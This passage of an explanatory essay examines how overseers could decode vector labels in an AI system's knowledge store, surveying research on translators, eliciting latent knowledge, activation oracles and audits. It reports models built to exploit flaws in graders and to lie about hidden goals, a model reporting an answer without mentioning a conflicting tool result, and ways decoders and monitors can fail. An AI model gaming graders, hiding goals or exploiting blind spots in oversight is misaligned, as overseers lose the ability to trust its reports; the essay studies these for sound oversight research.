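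Andreas and Klein then looked for negation. They collected pairs of messages *f* and *f′* that matched a phrase and its opposite, and calculated the matrix *N* that came closest to

$$Nf=f'$$

for all the pairs. When they applied *N* to new messages, the listener's choices matched the negated phrase on 97% of shapes, and matched it completely in 45% of cases. Similar matrices for "and" and "or" matched completely in 37% and 19% of cases. The network had apparently developed something like logical operations without seeing a sentence.

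An overseer could use a negation matrix to see that two claims contradict each other, but would still need an anchor, such as a claim whose polarity is already known, to tell which one means "lowers". Negation in this experiment roughly reflected a vector through a central point, so the same matrix turns either claim's vector into approximately the other's.

Sometimes an overseer needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The simplest decoder multiplies each number in the label by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, works out when such a sum, plus a constant, can give exactly 1 for every true case and 0 for every false one. Suppose drug 1 lowers blood pressure and causes fainting, drug 2 only lowers blood pressure, drug 3 only causes fainting, and drug 4 does neither.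 If their labels have just two independent dimensions, an exact readout of both properties requires

$$h_1-h_2=h_3-h_4$$

because each side is the difference that fainting makes. The truth values have to fit the same equation. For "lowers blood pressure", it becomes 1 − 1 = 0 − 0, and for "causes fainting" it becomes 1 − 0 = 1 − 0. For "does both", it becomes 1 − 0 = 0 − 0, which is false, so no exact readout of that kind exists. The overseer can still read the two properties separately and combine the answers.

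Quigley tested two well-known sets of word vectors, each with 300 numbers per word, on 76 properties of about 530 everyday things. In principle, 300 numbers were more than enough, but none of the properties had an exact readout. A score with a cut-off did much better. In the typical case, a word with the property scored higher than one without it about 95% of the time, even for words left out of training. Anyone with examples whose answers are known can therefore build a useful but imperfect detector.

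Relations between items are harder to read from vector labels. Quigley shows that a readout that multiplies the entries of two vectors together can recover "is the same as" or "is greater than" exactly only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items. For 10,000 doses, each label would need at least 10,000 numbers. Applying a cut-off to the readout again makes the problem easier, because one number per dose is then enough to tell which of two doses is larger. A graph can also store the order as arrows, so nobody has to extract it from the labels.

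### Translation without examples

All of these methods depend on some connection between vectors and known content. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a familiar one without matched pairs, that is, without vectors of the same text from both encoders. Given vectors of different texts from each encoder, it learns to map each set into a shared space and out again. The translated vectors must be hard to tell from real ones, must return to their starting point when translated back, and must keep their distances from one another.

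The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vectors that the familiar encoder would have produced. For some pairs of encoders, vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake. Vec2vec could do far more than Cowley and colleagues' comparison of water words with temperatures because a large set of vectors has many more distinctive features than 18 labels. Once the vectors are in a familiar space, an inverter for that space can turn them into text. Jha and colleagues recovered some of the content of emails this way.

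However, both encoders had learned from human writing, and they presumably arranged their vectors similarly because they had learned about similar things. The labels in a QNR store that began as a summary of the medical literature might also be arranged similarly, but a label for a concept that the system invented would have no counterpart in an encoder trained on human writing.

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2023), Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues studied the conditions under which people could translate whale sounds without a dictionary. In their theory, the translator has a large sample of the unknown language and a good model of which statements are plausible in the known one. Wrong translations produce nonsense, so the translator rejects them.

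A simplified version of the argument shows how much data this takes. Suppose there are *K* possible translations, and each wrong one turns any given statement into nonsense with probability *α*. The chance that some wrong translation survives *m* independent statements is at most

$$K(1-\alpha)^m\le K e^{-\alpha m}$$

With 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair 18 unknown labels with 18 words, about 410 statements reduce this chance to 1% if *α* is 0.1. The number of possible translations has little effect because the number of statements needed grows only with its logarithm.

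The probability that a wrong translation produces nonsense matters much more. A translation that swaps "raises" and "lowers" everywhere would still produce fluent medical claims. If only one statement in 1,000 exposed the error, it would take about 4,600 statements to rule out that one translation with the same confidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two artificial languages. One consists of statements about a knowledge graph, and translating it means matching that graph's nodes to those of a known graph. Translation error falls as the language becomes more complex and as the two graphs have more in common, so a richly connected graph with vector labels should be easier to translate than a sparse one. The theory addresses how much data is enough, but it doesn't provide a fast way to search the possible translations. It also assumes that the correct translation is among the candidates,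 which won't be true if the system has concepts that human language lacks.

### Equations instead of words

Physics provides the best example of a graph that made its own labels readable. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), trained graph networks to predict how simulated particles move. Each particle is a node. For every pair of particles, the network computes a message, which is a learned vector on the edge between them. It adds up the messages that reach particle *i* and computes the particle's acceleration from the sum:

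$$m_{ij}=\phi_e(x_i,x_j),\qquad a_i=\phi_v\Big(\sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here *xᵢ* contains the particle's position and other properties, and *φₑ* and *φᵥ* are neural networks. The messages are initially as hard to interpret as any other vector label.

The structure limits what they can become. Suppose all the particles have the same mass, so acceleration is proportional to force. If one neighbour sends message *m₁* and causes acceleration *a₁*, and another sends *m₂* and causes *a₂*, then together they must cause *a₁* + *a₂*, because forces add up. So the network has to satisfy

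$$\phi_v(m_1+m_2)=\phi_v(m_1)+\phi_v(m_2)$$

A continuous function that preserves addition for all messages is linear, so it can only stretch, rotate or otherwise mix the numbers by fixed amounts. If a message also has no more numbers than a force has, it can't contain any other information, so it must be the force between two particles, written in unfamiliar coordinates.

Cranmer and colleagues limited the messages either by making them short or by penalising unnecessary numbers. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit a set of numbers, and recovered the force laws of several simulated systems. The method also produced a new formula from a simulation of dark matter. The extracted formulas made more accurate predictions than the networks on data unlike the training data.

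Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used real data in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network had to learn a number for each body as well as the interaction between every pair. Symbolic regression turned the learned interaction into Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F=G\,\frac{M_1M_2}{r^2}$$

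The learned number for each body turned out to be its mass. Nobody had given the network any of the masses or the formula.

But the researchers had provided a lot of other knowledge. They assumed that the laws don't depend on where the solar system is or which way it faces, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that two bodies pull on each other equally. They also knew which node was Jupiter and where it was at every moment. Even so, orbits determine only the product of *G* and a mass, and a small moon barely moves its neighbours, so its orbit contains little information about its mass.

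This method might work for doses and blood pressures in a medical store. If the edge from a drug to blood pressure carried only the size of the effect, and the system added up the effects of all the drugs a patient takes, engineers could fit a formula to the edge's vector and see whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure. Most claims don't combine so simply. Two trials that report the same result don't make a drug twice as effective, and no known law restricts what a vector for "funds" can contain.

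The solar-system result therefore supports Drexler's view that structure can make labels readable, but the conditions were strict. The network had to use the graph, its messages could carry little extra information, and people already knew what the nodes represented and the rule for combining messages. A graph whose labels hold thousands of unrestricted numbers does not limit its messages in this way.

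### Decoding a label with its neighbours

A decoder could read only the label on C, or also the labels on D, P, T and the edges between them. The most closely related evidence is mixed on whether this extra context helps.

Bazzani and Mossing gave their autoencoder a weighted combination of vectors from earlier positions in the text. This improved its judgement of when a book was written and made little difference on their other tests. Supplying vectors from 12 consecutive positions separately produced the same pattern. The descriptions also copied more of the text word for word, with an average of 11 consecutive tokens, up from about 3.

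Averaging vectors can also hide content. In the secret-word models, the word was easiest to recover from one position, so averaging over more positions made recovery worse. When a model had invented a fact, signs of the invention ran through the whole passage, and averaging helped until the window extended beyond it. In a graph, averaging within a region would probably help recover a topic the whole region shares, but make a reversed claim in a single label harder to recover.

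These researchers combined neighbouring positions in a text, but no study seems to have compared decoding a label with and without its neighbours in a knowledge graph. Such a comparison would have to measure both accuracy and the number of errors caught, because one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a store contains many claims like C, and 95% of them correctly state that a drug lowers blood pressure. The other 5% have the effect reversed. A decoder that reads only the label gets the direction right 80% of the time, whichever it is. A decoder that also sees the neighbours can tell that the system recommends the drug for high blood pressure, so it expects "lowers". When the label looks like "raises", there are two explanations:

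$$\frac{\text{label means "lowers"}}{\text{label means "raises"}}=\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.05\times 0.8}=\frac{19}{4}$$

"Lowers" is still the more likely reading, so a decoder that always picks the more likely reading will translate every claim as "lowers". It is right 95% of the time but misses every reversed claim. The decoder that ignores the neighbours is right 80% of the time, and it catches 80% of the reversed claims but also produces many false alarms.

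Using neighbours to build the dictionary is safer than using them to read a particular entry. If 5,000 claims show that a vector direction means "lowers", one reversed claim among them barely affects that conclusion. An overseer can then apply the dictionary to C alone and notice that its label conflicts with everything around it. The solar-system network was similar in that one formula had to fit every pair of bodies.

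Neighbours can also help check a description after it is written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim in a description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby positions. If separate readings of C and both of its edges all mention blood pressure, the topic is probably right. Agreement is less useful for checking the direction of the effect, which may appear only in C.

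### From arrows to sentences

Edge labels are harder to decode alone, because a relation makes sense only with something at each end. An overseer could collect edges with similar labels and look at what they connect. If the edges run from manufacturers, charities and governments to trials, "funds" is a reasonable guess, although "regulates" would fit some of them. The overseer could then test the guess on edges whose source documents state who paid. Common relations such as "reports" and "relies on" wouldn't need decoding if they had plain-text types.

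Once the nodes and edges have names, turning a small graph into prose is a familiar task. The WebNLG project, which began in 2017, paired sets of up to seven linked facts with matching text so that researchers could train programs to write such descriptions. From the six-node graph, such a program could write: "The recommendation relies on the claim that D lowers blood pressure. A trial reports this claim. The manufacturer of D funded the trial."

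The arrows show that the trial reports the claim, not the reverse, and that both mentions of D refer to the same node. No single-label decoder can provide this information, and a decoder that compressed the whole subgraph into one vector before writing would have to recover it from the numbers.

Fluent writing can also hide problems. If C could decode to either "lowers" or "raises", the sentence should give both readings instead of the one that sounds better. Each phrase should also link back to its node, so an overseer who doubts "funded" can inspect that edge.

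The length of the text soon becomes a problem. At ten words per edge, the earlier example with 80 edges would need 800 words, which an overseer could read in a few minutes. The history of the bundle merged over three rounds has about 1,100 edges and would need 11,000 words. Software would have to summarise it, and the overseer would then depend on what a second program left out.

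## When a translation can be relied on

A graph written out as prose is only as trustworthy as the decoder behind it. Suppose a decoder describes node C as "D lowers blood pressure". An overseer can rely on that sentence if it meets four requirements:

- It matches the content that the system actually uses. If the system has the drug's effect backwards, the right translation is "D raises blood pressure", even though that is false.
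- It omits nothing that matters to the decision. If the label also holds "causes fainting", a doctor with a frail patient needs to know.
- It keeps the relations between nodes, so that the overseer can tell that the trial reports the claim and that every mention of D means the same drug.
- It stays correct as the system changes.

People tend to judge a description by whether it seems true. The correct translation of a reversed claim would seem false, so they would reject it and accept an incorrect one that seems true.

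### Saying what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains that training can produce a decoder with this fault. Drexler cites the report when he discusses systems that divide up the world differently from people.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some plans would leave a convincing fake in the diamond's place. A system that can predict the video of the fake presumably represents the switch somewhere in its internal state, so people train a "reporter" to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

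The training examples are simple enough for people to know the answers, so two different kinds of reporter would get them all right. A direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The same thing could happen with the medical store if people wrote the training descriptions by reading each claim's source:

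| Source report | Claim in the store | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowers | lowers | "lowers" | "lowers" | "lowers" |
| raises | raises | "raises" | "raises" | "raises" |
| lowers | raises | "raises" | "lowers" | "lowers" |

An overseer most needs to catch the case in the bottom row, but training rewards the wrong answer there. In the vault example, the system knows something that people don't. In the medical store example, it has made a mistake that people could correct if they saw it. In both examples, a human simulator hides the difference between the system's view and people's.

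### Why more examples don't help

Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't separate the two reporters. Let *T* be a direct translator and *S* a human simulator. If they give the same answer to every one of *n* examples, the data can't favour either:

$$\frac{P(T\mid\text{data})}{P(S\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(T)}{P(S)}\times 1^n$$

Ten million examples leave the odds where ten did.

Human mistakes make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator. If each reporter gives its preferred answer 99% of the time and the other answer 1%, every example that a person got wrong favours the human simulator by 99 to 1, and three of them favour it by 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. A larger dataset with the same rate of mistakes contains more of them, so it favours the human simulator even more strongly.

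Christiano and colleagues also consider better data. Someone could secretly tamper with the vault and then label what really happened. This would defeat a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who considers every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach people new tricks to look for, but the vault system may have learned something that the assistants can't explain within a reasonable computing budget. People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people wouldn't know how to label the examples.

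These are worst-case arguments, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which kind of reporter would result from training. A direct translator might be easier to learn, since the system has already worked out what happened. But an overseer can't tell from a good training score whether the reporter is a direct translator.

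Natural language autoencoders partly avoid the problem, because their main training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the vector, whatever people think of them. But human-style judgement can easily return. To reduce false statements, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised those that were verifiably false. The descriptions became much more accurate about the text. But if the original model had misread the text, accurately describing the misreading would have reduced the reward. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

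### Translating back into a vector

The easiest way to test a description is to turn it back into a vector and compare that with the original. A close match shows that the text carries a lot of information about the vector, but the information may not be in the text's ordinary meaning. The two halves of an autoencoder could develop a private code, for example in the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. They found little evidence of one, because the rebuilt vectors were nearly as good as before.

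A description can also pass this test with an important detail wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds vectors to rank competing descriptions of a vector. It ranked the vector's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the competitor was a fluent copy of the vector's own description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

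Denamganaï attributes this to the training, in which a description never has to rule anything out. A sentence about D and blood pressure may be enough to pick out C's vector from thousands of others, whether it contains "raises" or "lowers". The experiment used only one autoencoder and treated its descriptions as correct, although such descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false texts. Denamganaï suggests adding rival descriptions to the training.

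More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably improve descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written, and less likely to mention a plausible method behind a maths answer, while reconstruction continued to improve. They point out that a description could score well by copying out the original text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became better for predicting a model's behaviour during training but also gained unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the increase may depend on the model or the training method. Chen's alternative rewards a description according to the whole range of vectors that would fit it, which limited the growth in unsupported details.

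### Changing a label

A stronger test is to change the label. If an engineer changes C from "lowers" to "raises", the description should change to "raises", the system should stop recommending D for high blood pressure, and descriptions of unrelated drugs should stay the same.

Decoders can fail this test badly. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a system that recognises emotions from action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles. A decoder read the system's internal vector and wrote a short explanation naming the movements involved. When the researchers removed one of those movements from the vector, the decoder dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. The decoder had learned which movements usually occur together, and it filled in the missing one from the others. After the researchers trained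 it to reflect such changes, it reliably dropped the removed movement.

The overseer has to predict the particular change in the description when the label changes, because a description can change with the label without translating it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

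The engineer also needs a vector for "raises", which may come from a decoder that has the two words swapped. The new description would then look right, because the same mistake would affect both steps. The system's behaviour should expose the swap, because the system would stop recommending D just after the engineer had supposedly written that D lowers blood pressure. The test therefore has to include behaviour that people can read without the decoder.

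A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a planned rhyme, about half of the attempts worked. They suggest that the others may have failed because the plan had more influence at a different layer, was spread over several words, or was imperfectly preserved in the translation. None of these explanations would mean that the description was wrong. In a graph, an edit might also fail because the system has a second copy of the claim in its parameters.

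### Whose knowledge the description contains

A decoder built from a language model already contains a lot of general knowledge. If it can identify drug D from a vector, it can supply the drug's textbook effect even if the vector doesn't encode it. For most drugs the translation would look excellent, but if the vector encoded a reversed claim, the decoder would still output "lowers" and hide the error.

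*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. Two decoders answered questions such as what currency a country uses, given only a language model's internal vectors for a text about the country. An ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions from the text, without the vectors. With a Llama model, the better decoder and the copy that read the text each answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the other decoder answered 38%. These questions therefore couldn't show that either decoder had extracted anything from the vectors beyond what was in the text.

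They then trained a model on biographies of invented people, which included their favourite foods, drinks and games, and confirmed that it had learned these facts. Neither decoder answered any question about these people correctly. Finally, they trained the decoders, but not the target model, on the invented people. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the vectors contained no such facts. The better decoder from the earlier test scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but 45% is well above chance.

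| Who had learned the invented facts | Score of a faithful decoder | Score of the better decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | Above zero, if the facts were in the vectors | 0% |
| Only the decoder | No better than guessing | 12–45% |

The models in these experiments were small, at about 8 billion parameters. The later oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained could answer some questions about invented people. The small model that Bazzani and Mossing tested did better with descriptions of its vectors than with the text, which suggests that the descriptions don't only repeat the text. But the decoder may have become better at reading than the model.

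This confusion remains a problem for newer tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites it as a reason such decoders are hard to evaluate, because a decoder that rebuilds the text and answers from that can score as well as one that actually reads the model's state.

A hospital could adapt the planting test by storing claims about ten invented drugs, with a coin toss to decide whether each raises or lowers blood pressure. A decoder that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The test should also include real drugs with their effects reversed, in a copy of the store that isn't used for patient care, because a decoder might translate the labels of unfamiliar drugs accurately but give the textbook effects of familiar ones whatever their labels encode.

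A good result on planted facts may not carry over to the rest of the store, because the system learned its other facts differently. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and found that the training method strongly affected how easy they were to audit. Models that learned a behaviour from written documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

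### Asking a second decoder

Agreement between two decoders is much weaker evidence that a translation is correct if they make the same mistakes. If each is wrong about the direction of an effect 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if both rely on the same textbook knowledge, they could be wrong together nearly 5% of the time, mostly on claims that contradict that knowledge.

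Li and colleagues' results suggest that a decoder may need to share the target's knowledge to describe it, which favours building the decoder from a copy of the target. But a copy can also share the target's tendency to conceal information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models trained to keep a secret word. Oracles built on the original model could recover the hidden concepts from the vectors, but fine-tuned oracles developed blind spots for particular concepts.

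An overseer could use both kinds of translator and investigate when they disagree. If the copy describes C as "a treatment" and the outside decoder describes it as "raises blood pressure", the first description is suspiciously vague. This check still fails if both descriptions leave out the same thing.

### What happened in audits

Audits are a more practical test, because people plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of the model that exploited flaws in graders, the autoencoder helped agents find the root cause but did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. When the agents could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Someone overseeing a store that links to its sources may likewise learn more from searching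 those sources than from a decoder.

The result also depended on which layer of the model the vectors came from. When an autoencoder was trained on vectors from a later layer, its descriptions covered particular habits but never the flaws in graders that explained them. An overseer of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which layer to choose.

A good average result in an audit can also hide a serious gap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an activation oracle on eight models that lied about hidden goals. For each model, a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer at least 80% of the time. But when the threshold was set so that the oracle would wrongly flag only 2% of honest answers, it caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models, and only 18 of 282 (6%) from the eighth. An overseer who had tested the oracle only on the easiest model would have trusted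 it far too much.

Other tools sometimes work better. In AuditBench, the most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, which doesn't require translating vectors.

Decoders have been least useful for predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances, which is one of the overseer's tasks. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description of its vector whether the mark had misled it. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the decoder's training. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading vectors were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the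 model's behaviour. They suggest that the vectors may hold little information of this kind.

Descriptions have been more useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its vectors mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions didn't have to be reliable, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

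Storing knowledge as readable text would avoid the need for a decoder, but people still might not be able to see what the system was using. In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and further analysis suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become harder to use for monitoring.

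### Concepts without words

A decoder can also fail because human language has no suitable expression for what a label holds. Drexler's grid of faces shows a mild version of this problem. He puts the typical number of dimensions in a space of faces at roughly 100. If each dimension had only two distinguishable settings, the space would contain 2¹⁰⁰ different faces. A witness who chose one of four options for each of ten features, such as hair and age, could give 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ different descriptions, or about a million. On average, each description would fit

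$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{20}}=2^{80}\approx 1.2\times 10^{24}$$

faces. That might be enough to tell whether the person wears glasses, but not to tell two sisters apart. Whether the loss matters depends on the decision. For faces, the overseer can look at the picture instead. A concept that combines hundreds of blood tests into a measure of risk might have no picture, and an overseer might have to learn it from examples of patients who score high and low.

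A translator should therefore mark what it couldn't express, for instance when the vector rebuilt from its description is far from the original.

In more extreme cases, the system may divide up the world so differently that no part of it matches a human concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which this can't happen. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden concepts. A concept Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

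$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The equation on the left, called mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything the two things have in common. The condition on the right, where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about Λ, is called redundancy and means that either thing alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, either of two distant parts is enough to determine that temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

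If a person's concept is a natural latent, and the AI system's own concept also accounts for everything the two things have in common, then the person's concept is a function of the system's:

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{person}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{system}})=0$$

The two parts share the temperature, and the system's concept has to contain everything they share, so it must contain the temperature. The conditions are also necessary. The system could use a complete description of either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its concept, and a person who wants a guarantee in both cases needs a concept that can be determined from either one alone.

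Something similar may hold for a drug's effect on blood pressure. With enough patients, researchers could find the effect in either of two hospitals' records. A system that can explain why the two hospitals get similar results should therefore represent the effect and its direction, even without a word for it. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

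This is some reason to expect that a translation exists, but it doesn't show the overseer how to find one, and the information might be spread across hundreds of labels. The theorem also assumes that the person and the system make the same predictions, which isn't true of a system that has D's effect backwards. At most, the two might agree about drugs in general, so that people could learn from the other drugs which vectors mean "raises" and "lowers" and then read D's label correctly.

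Natural latents don't always exist, either. For example, the only evidence of a manufacturer's reason for funding a trial may be one private memo, so no two separate sources would each reveal it. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the system's concept of that motive matches a human one.

### Labels that change their meaning

Even a perfect translation can go out of date as meanings drift. The commenter who noticed that Drexler hadn't mentioned drift pointed out that it is common in natural languages, which adapt as knowledge grows, and in the brains of mice, and added that "refinement" might be a better word. If so, preventing all drift would also prevent the system from improving its concepts.

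Refining a label can mislead an overseer because the old translation still sounds right. Suppose a label meant "blood pressure above 140" when engineers built the decoder, which translates it as "high blood pressure". After retraining, the same label means "above 130". The decoder still translates it as "high blood pressure", but the system now treats a patient with a reading of 135 differently.

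*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an autoencoder usually still works after its model is lightly retrained. But the paper measured this by the share of variance explained, which is an average over many vectors and would barely change if one concept in 10,000 had completely changed its meaning.

An overseer could keep a fixed set of cases with known answers, including patients with readings of 125, 135 and 145, and run them after each update. A new result for the patient at 135 would reveal the change. The cases can detect drift only in the concepts they cover, so the set should focus on concepts that affect treatment.

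### How many checks are enough

A decoder that translates most labels correctly may still get most arguments wrong. If each translation is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a 20-label argument are correct is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. For the drug example, with twelve labels on its nodes and edges, it is 54%. To get a 20-label argument wholly right 95% of the time, the decoder could make a mistake on only about one label in 390.

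The decoder's errors probably aren't independent. Up to 95% of arguments could be wholly correct if the errors all fell in the same few arguments, but every argument could contain exactly one error if they were spread evenly. The accuracy for single labels doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so researchers should test whole arguments too. They should also count how many errors would change the decision, since some, such as a wrong date, may be harmless.

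Testing can put a limit on the overall error rate. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen labels, somehow know the right translation of each, and find no errors. The largest error rate *p* that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.01$$

So they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A store with a million labels could still contain up to about 10,000 mistakes.

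The check provides almost no information about rare, dangerous labels. If ten of the million labels describe how to make a poison, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes any of them is about 0.3%. The decoder could translate all ten as soup recipes and almost certainly pass the check. People would have to check about 259,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including even one of the ten.

Overseers would do better to choose some of the checks deliberately. They can trace each consequential recommendation and check the labels behind it, which in the drug example means checking twelve labels rather than a million. They can also test the decoder on known examples of dangerous content, worded in many different ways. These checks aren't random samples, so the 1% limit wouldn't apply to their results. They would also miss dangerous content that nobody had thought to test for and no recommendation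 had yet used.
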